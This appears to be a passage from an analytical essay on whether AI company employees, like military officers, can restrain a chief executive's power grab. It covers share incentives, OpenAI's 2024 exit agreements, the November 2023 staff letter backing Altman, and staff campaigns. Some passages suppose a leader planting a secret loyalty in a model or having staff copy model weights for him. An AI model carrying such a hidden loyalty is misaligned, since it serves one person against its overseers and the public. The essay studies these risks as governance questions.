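| Refuse | Loses $2 million if the company fires her, and the price of the rest may fall | Loses the pension if a court-martial dismisses him, keeps it if the judge finds the order unlawful |
| Comply and say nothing | Keeps $4 million, as long as the company prospers | Keeps the pension, unless a court later convicts him of a serious crime |

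The officer and the researcher both have a great deal to lose by quitting, but it is probably easier for the researcher, because a competitor may replace the shares she forfeits, while nobody will replace the officer's pension.

Refusing is different. Let V be the value of her vested shares, U the value of her unvested shares, q the chance that the company fires her for refusing, and f the fraction by which the share price falls if her refusal exposes the plot. Her expected loss is

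qU + f(V + (1 − q)U)

The first part is what she forfeits if the company fires her, and the second is the fall in value of the shares she still holds. Suppose the chance of being fired, q, is 50% and the fall in share value, f, is 30%. She expects to lose $1.9 million, with $1 million from the first part and $0.9 million from the second. An officer with the same 50% chance of losing his pension expects to lose about $0.85 million, which is close to her loss from the first part alone.

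The officer does not face this second loss, because his pension stays the same if his commander goes to prison. His pension does depend on the government continuing to pay it. Under federal law, he would also lose his retired pay if convicted of treason or seditious conspiracy, which gives him a financial reason to stay out of a plot that might fail.

The 30% is invented, but shares do move that much. Anthropic's opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21% without any scandal, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). By 3 December they stood 45% above the listing price of $83, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Staff may get used to such swings, but a fall caused by losing a chief executive to a criminal investigation is unlikely to reverse within two weeks.

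A researcher can't protect herself by selling her shares before she speaks out. While she knows of a plot that investors don't know about, insider-trading law forbids her to sell or to set up a new trading plan. A plan she made earlier would still run, so an employee who already sells a few shares every quarter under such a plan is in a better position to speak out.

Owning shares does not always give a researcher a reason to stay silent. If she thinks the plot will come out anyway, she will lose the least money if it is stopped early, before it ruins the company. This might lead her to tell a director quietly, which is a good start. But her shares give her much less reason to go to the authorities if the directors do nothing, and no reason if she expects the plot to succeed and enrich the company.

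How much the value of employees' shares depends on one person varies by company. In *OpenAI governance by force*, Asplund argued in late 2023 that the growth in OpenAI employees' holdings was directly linked to Altman's skill at raising money. A tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion was pending when the board dismissed him. Google DeepMind's staff, by contrast, hold shares in Alphabet, whose advertising business would carry on if DeepMind's chief executive left, so exposing him should cost them less.

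### OpenAI's exit agreements

The calculation assumes that an employee keeps her vested shares whatever she says in public, which OpenAI employees could not be sure of until May 2024.

OpenAI staff held profit participation units, which gave them a claim on the company's future profits and could be sold only in its tender offers. The paperwork they signed on joining said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones. A general release usually means that two sides give up legal claims against each other, and few new recruits seem to have worried about the clause. The document that leavers received was much longer, and it included a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI and a ban on disclosing that promise. OpenAI could also exclude leavers from its tender offers, which would leave them with units they could not sell.

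Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at the company, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to lose units worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so if people declined to sign. Altman wrote the next day that the clause should never have been in the company's documents, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed.

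Piper then published company documents from April 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' units or stop them from selling. His denial could still be true, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. But the threat worked whether or not he knew of it. OpenAI reversed its position in six days, writing to former staff on 23 May that it would not cancel vested units and releasing them from the promise of silence, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

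In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's staff agreements, in a letter that Senator Grassley's office gave to the Washington Post. They said the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers. They also said the promise not to criticise the company had included no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to inspect every such agreement and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already changed its exit terms.

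In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid an $18 million SEC penalty over agreements that discouraged clients from approaching the agency. A penalty of that size against OpenAI would equal a year's average share pay for about 12 of its employees.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had barred some departing employees from criticizing it, through terms in their severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company was removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. The terms came with extra money for leaving, which is milder pressure than a threat to take back pay that people have already earned.

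No one can say how many people OpenAI's clause kept quiet. Kokotajlo and others published the Right to Warn letter 12 days after the company released its former staff from it, which suggests that the clause had kept some people quiet.

Soldiers' pensions can be threatened this way too. Hegseth tried to reduce Senator Mark Kelly's rank and pension over the video about unlawful orders. But he had to act openly, through proceedings that Kelly could challenge, and a judge stopped him. OpenAI's former staff, by contrast, had a contract that they were not allowed to talk about.

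### What the founders hold

The largest holdings belong to founders. Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, revealed his stake this spring at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* reports that it was worth about $30 billion. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether he was right. He said he would appeal. Altman's position was unusual, at least in 2023. Asplund wrote that year that Altman had profited from his role through investments in other AI companies and side deals with Microsoft instead of taking shares in OpenAI.

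*Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* adds that all seven have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy. The pledge would leave each founder with about $4 billion, but it does not remove the motive to protect the share price, because the causes they support would bear most of the loss if it fell.

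A co-founder is probably the colleague best placed to confront a chief executive. If exposing OpenAI's chief executive cut the company's share price by 30%, co-founder Greg Brockman would lose $9 billion, although he could live as before on what was left.

Shares can also carry votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of Anthropic's voting power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If he is right, employees with shares may be able to refuse in a way soldiers never can, by voting against weakening a check on their leaders. Voting this way would cost them nothing unless they expected the change to raise the share price.

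### Does money in the bank make people freer?

The opposing view is that rich employees are better placed to refuse than officers because they no longer need the job. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed in $14 billion by June, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025, and that about 75 of them reached the cap of $30 million each. Someone with that much money can lose her job without changing how she lives.

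The arithmetic partly supports this. If the researcher in the example had already sold her vested shares, her expected loss from refusing would fall from $1.9 million to $1.3 million, and she would have $2 million that no employer could take away. But nobody seems to have tested whether staff who have sold shares are more willing to refuse. Kokotajlo, the best-known refuser, had most of his wealth at stake, which points the other way, but one unusually determined person is weak evidence about everyone else.

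The money is also unevenly spread. OpenAI's October 2025 sale was open only to people who had held their shares for at least two years. Most of Anthropic's staff in September had joined since the end of 2024, so on the usual schedule they had earned at most 44% of their first award. Reuters reports that the company's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested, and early employees probably own a large part of that. The people who can best afford to refuse have therefore often worked with the founders for years, while an engineer who notices something odd in the training data may be a recent recruit who has yet to earn most of their shares.

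Military pensions have a similar effect with a more useful result. An officer can retire on an immediate pension after 20 years of service, and by then he is usually a lieutenant colonel or above. So most of the officers who would first receive a plotter's orders can afford to refuse them.

A company could give its newer staff some of the same freedom by writing into every share award that all unvested shares vest immediately if it fires the holder after she has made a legally protected report. In the example, the researcher's expected loss would fall from $1.9 million to $1.2 million. Some employees who expected dismissal for other reasons would file a report first to collect the shares, so the company would need an outside arbitrator to decide disputed cases.

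## What did the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 show?

Employees who expose their chief executive usually act alone, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff acted together to support theirs. After the board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, 97% of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave. By the following Wednesday, Altman was set to return and most of the directors were set to leave. This seems discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI staff will help overseers restrain a leader, though how discouraging depends on why they signed.

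### From Friday to Wednesday

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and had a duty to its mission, not to investors. Besides Altman, its members were chairman Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had been thinking for at least a year about replacing Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

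The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

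On Friday 17 November the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that evening. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. Murati became interim chief executive.

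On Saturday Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had lawyers prepare papers for a company that could hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and stood to lose a lot if the staff scattered. McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (Piedmont Exedra). That night most of the staff, including Murati, publicly declared their support for Altman. At some point in the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and the others were more open to it, but the discussions soon ended without a merger.

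Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate his return. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Around midnight in San Francisco, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

In a letter circulated on Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff told the directors that "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. They added that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. More than 500 people had signed by the morning, and 747 out of 770 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now wrote publicly that he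 had "never intended to harm OpenAI" (Fortune (2023)).

The staff had powerful help from investors, who looked into suing the board. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that some investors considered writing the value of their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the directors. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter.

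D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held out through Monday and were ready to see whether staff would really quit. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November the company had announced Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director who stayed. Nadella has acknowledged that he vetoed some board candidates and approved others. Taylor's answer is that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

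### Did they sign for the money?

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at a valuation of $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December. Nobody had sent the money yet, and Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Suppose an employee hoped to sell $1 million of her holding, and put the chance of the sale going ahead at 90% if Altman returned and 10% if he did not. His return was worth $800,000 to her. If her signature, one of hundreds, raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, signing was worth $800. That is little to someone on an OpenAI salary, but she gave up almost nothing by signing, since the letter committed nobody to resign. Money could therefore have persuaded many people with no strong view of Altman to sign, even if none of them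 were unusually greedy.

In December 2023, current and former staff told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work at Microsoft, partly because of its corporate culture and partly because they might lose money (DailyAI, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, 2023). Microsoft had apparently promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and some staff doubted it would (Best of AI, a second-hand summary of the same interviews). A former employee who signed the letter told a journalist in 2025 that people had millions of dollars at stake and had talked a good deal with each other about how the crisis would affect the planned sale of employee shares.

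Sutskever, however, testified that he had not worried about losing his shares. His lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. He still owns them and thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees, so he is not a disinterested witness. He also speaks only for himself, and a founder may have less reason to worry than an engineer waiting to sell her first shares.

If the 23 people who didn't sign were mostly recent recruits with no equity to sell, the financial explanation would look stronger. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown, and because 97% of staff signed, a breakdown would be weak evidence for any explanation.

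### Loyalty, and the cost of standing out

Many employees seem to have admired Altman. Most of them declared their support on Saturday night, before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings.

But signing the letter was poor evidence that an employee trusted Altman. In recorded testimony for the same trial, a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023. After a long pause, she answered "Not always" (The Standard). She had supplied most of the evidence for dismissing him, and then signed the letter demanding his return. The former employee who talked about the share sale also said that many colleagues hadn't really trusted Altman.

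Some people told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, as Wccftech relates. Even a director was not immune, since staff spent the weekend pressing Sutskever to change sides. The pressure need not have involved any threats. Consider an employee who has no opinion about Altman and expects most of her colleagues to sign:

| What happens next | If she signs | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
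| The board gives way | She works for Altman, like everyone else | She works for Altman, who can see that she is one of very few who did not ask for him |
| The board holds out and most staff leave | She has the offer of a job at Microsoft | She stays at a company with few colleagues and doubtful funding, though Microsoft might still take her |
| The board holds out and most staff stay | She has insulted her directors, along with hundreds of others | She is in good standing |

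The last row is the only one where she does better by not signing, and even there a board could hardly punish hundreds of people. This is the kind of coordination game that Singh found in coups. The show of support on Saturday night helped Altman in the way that capturing the radio station helps plotters, because by Sunday everybody could see which side everybody else was on. An important difference is that plotters often have to exaggerate their support, and Altman probably didn't.

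The table explains the later signatures better than the early ones. People who signed on Monday morning could not be sure that 747 people would eventually sign, so some of them must have had reasons that did not depend on so many others signing.

### A board that would not explain itself

The reason the signatories gave most prominently was anger at the directors. They wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and complained that they had never properly explained why they dismissed Altman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, a newsletter published during the crisis, noted that the directors had not explained the dismissal even internally. Murati had pressed them for a fuller justification. Nadella said he couldn't get a straight answer either and called the affair "amateur city".

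The directors' case was stronger than they made it sound. Toner has since described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and resistance to oversight, with no single cause, which is hard to explain in a press release. Publishing the memo would also have exposed Murati as the main source of the evidence, two days or less after the board put her in charge.

Still, Sutskever's testimony supports much of the criticism. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested that the directors talk to several named employees, but he did not know whether anyone had. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to them himself. He had also relied on Murati's second-hand account of a dispute about a safety review, and told the lawyers he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

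Sutskever remembered a meeting where the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this was inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. In principle hers was the stronger argument, because a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity might serve it best by closing down. Sutskever agreed that this could be true in extreme circumstances but thought the answer was definitely no at the time. Toner's answer was also a disastrous message to staff, because she had not explained what was so wrong with Altman. The signatories claimed to be defending the mission too, so loyalty to it could not settle which side the staff should take, as one would expect when the principal cannot speak for itself.

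### The fear of collapse

Three witnesses at the trial said they wanted Altman back because they feared OpenAI would collapse, and none of them described this as faith in him. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He later voted, as a director, to reinstate Altman, and called it "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Murati said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, supported his return only because she feared OpenAI would otherwise collapse into Microsoft, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

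Campbell's evidence is probably the most persuasive of the three. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but her evidence on this point didn't help them much. Sutskever and Murati each had to explain a reversal, and saving the company is a more flattering explanation than most. But they testified under oath, and both also said damaging things about Altman, which people protecting him would not have done.

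The staff's fear that OpenAI would fall apart was partly of their own making. It would happen only if most of them left, and the letter made a mass departure much easier to believe. Each person could reasonably sign because the others were about to leave, even if hardly anyone wanted to. But the danger was also real. Two senior researchers on OpenAI's most advanced models, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had already quit, rivals were trying to hire the rest of the staff, and some customers were talking to Anthropic and Cohere.

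Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus" for the directors and gave Altman far more leverage. If the staff who later spoke to Business Insider were right, the threat was largely a bluff that most signatories would not have carried out. But the directors could not safely test it, because they might have lost the company if they had refused to give in.

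The best-supported explanations for why staff signed are fear that the company would collapse and the board's silence. Money was also a serious contributor, and fear of standing out probably accounts for some of the last signatures. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because no one surveyed the signatories at the time, and asking them now would mostly measure what they think of Altman today.

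### OpenAI's reading, and the verdict

OpenAI has treated the letter as an endorsement of Altman. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to intervene in the company's restructuring and argued that staff had backed Altman to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) replied that there was "zero support" for this argument and that the employees had backed Altman sincerely. Its lawyers brought up the letter again at the trial.

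The company had a fair complaint if the coalition meant that money was the only motive. But the pending share sale is some evidence that money was a motive, and Murati's testimony a year later shows that people could sign in good faith while doubting Altman's honesty. Employees could sincerely support his return during the crisis and still think him a poor choice in normal circumstances.

The same document argued that the nonprofit came out of the crisis "stronger than ever". Within months, the new board added five independent directors, tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline of the kind that would have been useful to Murati. But Campbell worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team that worked on controlling very powerful AI and Campbell's team, which had studied, among other things, the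 danger of a few companies holding too much AI capability. She left at the end of that year.

The trial did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman or why the staff wanted him back, because the court did not have to decide either question. The jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

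### Were they like soldiers siding with a commander?

In both Sulla's case and Altman's, a body with legal authority dismissed a leader, his subordinates took his side, and the body gave way. Altman reportedly spoke of an "evil coup", which gave staff the belief that Sulla's legions seem to have had, that they were defending the rightful leader against usurpers. But OpenAI's board had a much stronger legal position than Sulla's opponents. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. The law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

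American officers behaved very differently in April 1951, when Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur. MacArthur was hugely popular and much of the public was furious, but General Matthew Ridgway took over his command and the war went on. If 97% of MacArthur's officers had threatened to resign unless Truman reinstated him and then stepped down, it would have been the worst crisis of civilian control in the country's history, even without any violence.

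But OpenAI's staff were not military officers, and nobody asked them to break the law. They threatened only to leave, which they were free to do. The directors kept their legal powers until they gave them up by agreement. Nobody had elected the directors, so defying them was not an attack on democracy. Unlike Sulla's men, the staff had no weapons. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI staff would help a chief executive commit a crime. Signing a petition with 746 other people is a much smaller step than copying a model's weights for a chief executive whom the board has locked out.

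The letter is much stronger evidence about whether a board can rely on staff to accept a dismissal. The employees did not know the directors' reasons, so their reaction could not have depended on how good those reasons were. If the memo had described a plan to build a secret loyalty into ChatGPT, and the board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid, the staff would presumably have signed the same letter. Such evidence might have made the directors more willing to speak, but it would also have given them more reason to fear leaks and more sources to protect.

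Soldiers' norms would have helped the board here, because an officer accepts a commander's lawful dismissal without needing to hear the reasons. That habit would be harmful at a company where the chief executive controls the board, since staff would also accept the dismissal of the one director who had caught him doing wrong. It seems safer for a board to give staff reasons they can check. It could have an outside law firm test the evidence in secret before the vote and publish a summary with the announcement. At OpenAI, the law firm's review came after the dismissal and finished in March 2024, more than three months after Toner and McCauley had left the board.

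## Does the freedom to quit and protest make AI staff a better check?

OpenAI's staff got their way in November 2023 by threatening to leave together, which soldiers cannot lawfully do. An AI researcher can also join a competitor within weeks and criticise her old employer in public, as long as she doesn't reveal its trade secrets. These freedoms seem to make AI staff better placed than officers to restrain a leader, but quitting removes the people most likely to object from the company, where they could do the most good.

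### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the choice between quitting and protesting in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Leaders learn that someone is unhappy either way, but they learn why only through voice. Voice takes more effort, though, and people tend to use it less when leaving is easy. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes members put off leaving, which gives voice time to work.

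One of his examples is a state school that gets worse. The parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools. They would also have complained the most, so the school loses its best critics and has little financial reason to improve. Leaders may even welcome losing these critics. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that they may want some "limited opportunities for exit" for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable".

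Hirschman later qualified this account in an article with the same title as the book. He had treated protest as a cost to the protester, but the protests of 1970, after the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, reminded him that it isn't always one. In 1993 he also acknowledged that exit can encourage voice. In East Germany in 1989, the large number of people leaving drove others, who wanted to stay, to demand change in the streets.

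Loyalty can also keep people quiet. Hirschman wondered why unhappy officials had not resigned over Vietnam. General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff for much of that war, reportedly came to regret not resigning and said he had believed he could do more good by staying. AI researchers who worry about their employer often give the same reason for staying.

### Officers who want to leave

An Air Force pilot owes ten years of service after flight training, twice what an academy graduate owes. Even after that, an officer has to ask the service to accept his resignation. Under Article 85 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, he is a deserter if he leaves for good before the service accepts it.

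Soldiers can't strike over their conditions either. Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to organise such a strike or to join a union that bargains over military service. When Congress passed the ban in 1978, it declared that strikes "have no place in the armed forces". Soldiers may still petition Congress, consult a lawyer and complain through official channels.

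Scholars disagree about whether a senior officer should ever resign in protest. In 2014 some critics of Barack Obama's strategy against Islamic State wanted General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to resign. Strategic Insights' *Should General Dempsey Resign?* sets out both sides. The defence analyst Seth Cropsey argued that a commander who resigned with a clear and respectful explanation would prompt a debate the country needed. Peter Feaver called this bad advice.

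Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, argues that officers can already advise against a policy within the chain of command, and that if civilians reject the advice, the country is very unlikely to gain from a public crisis between generals and elected leaders. The historian Richard Kohn goes further in *On Resignation*, arguing that a top commander who resigned in protest would politicise the military and undermine civilian control, and would probably fail to change the policy. The strictest version of this view, which Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation?* calls civilian supremacist, is that elected leaders have the right to be wrong, and officers may only advise them discreetly or answer questions from Congress.

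The retired general James Dubik defends resignation in *Taking a "Pro" Position on Principled Resignation*. He notes that Americans hold soldiers responsible for what they do on the battlefield, and argues that generals should be just as responsible for strategic decisions. Don Snider, in *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016), argues that senior officers are always free to dissent on moral grounds because they have obligations to their profession and the public as well as to civilian leaders. Menchaca-Bagnulo (2019), in *Officer Resignation and the Space Between Theory and Practice*, uses the republican tradition in political thought to set strict limits on when such dissent is proper.

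Feaver and Kohn's objection to resignation is more convincing for policy disputes than for power grabs. They want to stop officers from using resignation to pressure elected civilians, but an officer who resigned over an executive coup would be defending the elections that give civilians their authority. Their objection applies even less to AI staff, because voters don't elect an AI company's chief executive. Kohn's practical point that resignation often changes nothing applies better to AI staff. For example, the early retirement of the head of Southern Command did not stop the boat strikes.

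### What staff campaigns have won

Technology workers have protested together on a scale that would put soldiers in prison.

| Campaign | Who took part | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | 3,000 Google staff signed a letter | An end to Google's work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage | Google did not renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI |
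| Google walkout, 2018 | 20,000 staff and contractors stopped work for a day | Action on sexual harassment | Google stopped forcing full-time staff to take such claims to private arbitration |
| Project Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Dozens of Google staff | An end to a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI staff | Refusal of the military terms that Anthropic had rejected | OpenAI made its own deal with the Department of War |
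| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | More than 1,300 staff of AI companies | US government support for tools to slow AI development if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The figures for 2018 come from *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), the fullest study of the early campaigns. Maven was the clearest success. The press revealed the project in March, staff published their letter in April, and Google announced its retreat in June. About a dozen employees also resigned. In October Google withdrew from bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. Other researchers succeeded outside Google that year. Fifty of them threatened to boycott a South Korean university over its work with an arms company, and the university soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons.

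The victory over Maven did not last. Other contractors, including Palantir, took on the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Two Google employees protesting against a censored search engine for China had warned that staff campaigns against one project after another "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

Google also became less tolerant of protest. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in organising. Google said they had broken data-security rules, and the employees called the firings retaliation. In the 2024 sit-ins, staff occupied offices in New York and California, and Google had fired 28 of them by the next day. The dismissals show that by 2024 Google could lose 50 people over a contract without changing course. It might still not have fired the Maven signatories, because signing a letter is less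 disruptive than occupying an office.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that signatories of the 2026 military letter wanted both companies to resist pressure to loosen their limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that the government could not play one off against the other. They failed in the most important respect, because OpenAI made a deal with the Department.

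"Pacing the Frontier" was a different kind of campaign. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by early August. According to SmarterX, the signatories wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they included senior executives, including Dario Amodei. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI development.

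Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why chief executives might welcome such a letter. Each company may prefer that everyone slows down but fears losing ground if it slows down alone. The letter is poor evidence that staff can restrain their leaders, because many of those leaders were asking for the same thing. The September White House accord mainly covers monitoring and outside evaluation, so the signatories haven't yet obtained much of what they asked for.

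The record suggests that staff can change a decision that is public, unpopular and easy to reverse. A secret loyalty would meet none of these conditions until somebody exposed it.

### Bargaining power since 2018

Belfield attributes the early successes to a shared culture and to scarce talent. Staff have bargaining power when they can hurt the company by refusing to cooperate and can withstand the consequences of refusing. He thought AI staff could do both, because skilled replacements were hard to find and a researcher who quit could easily get another well-paid job. He quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that the best thing researchers could do was "vote with their feet". On Hirschman's view, this advice was convenient for a chief executive, because critics who leave no longer push for change from inside the company.

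Belfield expected these conditions largely to continue but was unsure whether companies' demand for staff would keep up with the supply. Demand has clearly held up for the best researchers, given what companies now pay them. The other conditions have mostly become worse for staff:

- A company can replace more of their labour. AI agents at Anthropic already do many times more hours of research work than people do, so a strike by researchers would stop less of it.
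- Belfield thought consumer companies were vulnerable to bad publicity. Frontier AI companies now also sell heavily to businesses and governments, which are less likely to join a boycott.
- He worried that newcomers would be less united than people who had attended the same small conferences for years. Since then, the leading companies have hired thousands of newcomers.
- The government can now punish a company for keeping limits that its staff support, as it punished Anthropic.

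Nobody seems to have repeated Belfield's study, so this judgement rests on scattered evidence. The evidence suggests that staff now have less power from being hard to replace, and relatively more from what they can reveal. Even if a company's AI agents can write its code, an engineer who publicly explains what the code is for may still badly hurt the company.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 had more effect than most. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our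 lives”*, 2026) and called on other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

By the next day his post had more than 115 million views. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested and shortly before Anthropic's listing. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

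His exit also led colleagues to speak out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two other Anthropic researchers went public the same night. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. Coxon had claimed that executives express fears in private and tone them down for the press. If that is true, he did something useful in Singh's terms, because his colleagues now know that others share their doubts and that at least one senior person will say so publicly. Amodei pledged to bring in independent evaluators the same month, though nothing shows that Coxon was the reason.

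Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, left earlier in the year with much less effect. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked his announcement for saying little about what was wrong. He planned to become "invisible for a period of time". A resignation this vague gives colleagues no specific practice to object to.

Coxon's warning was mainly about the danger of the technology, so he could give it without revealing secrets. An engineer who had found a secret loyalty would have to disclose confidential details to be believed, and American law protects her much better if she takes them to an official than if she posts them online.

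### Who is left after the objectors quit

Suppose a company has 100 people who could notice or obstruct a power grab, and 30 of them would object. If 20 of the objectors quit, 10 remain among 80 staff, and their share falls from 30% to 12.5%. What happens next depends on whom the company hires and on whether the resignations change anyone's mind:

| Situation | Objectors | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
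| Before anyone quits | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| After 20 objectors quit | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| The company hires 20 people, of whom 30% would object | 16 | 100 | 16% |
| The company hires 20 people, of whom none would object | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| The company hires nobody, but the resignations persuade 14 colleagues | 24 | 80 | 30% |

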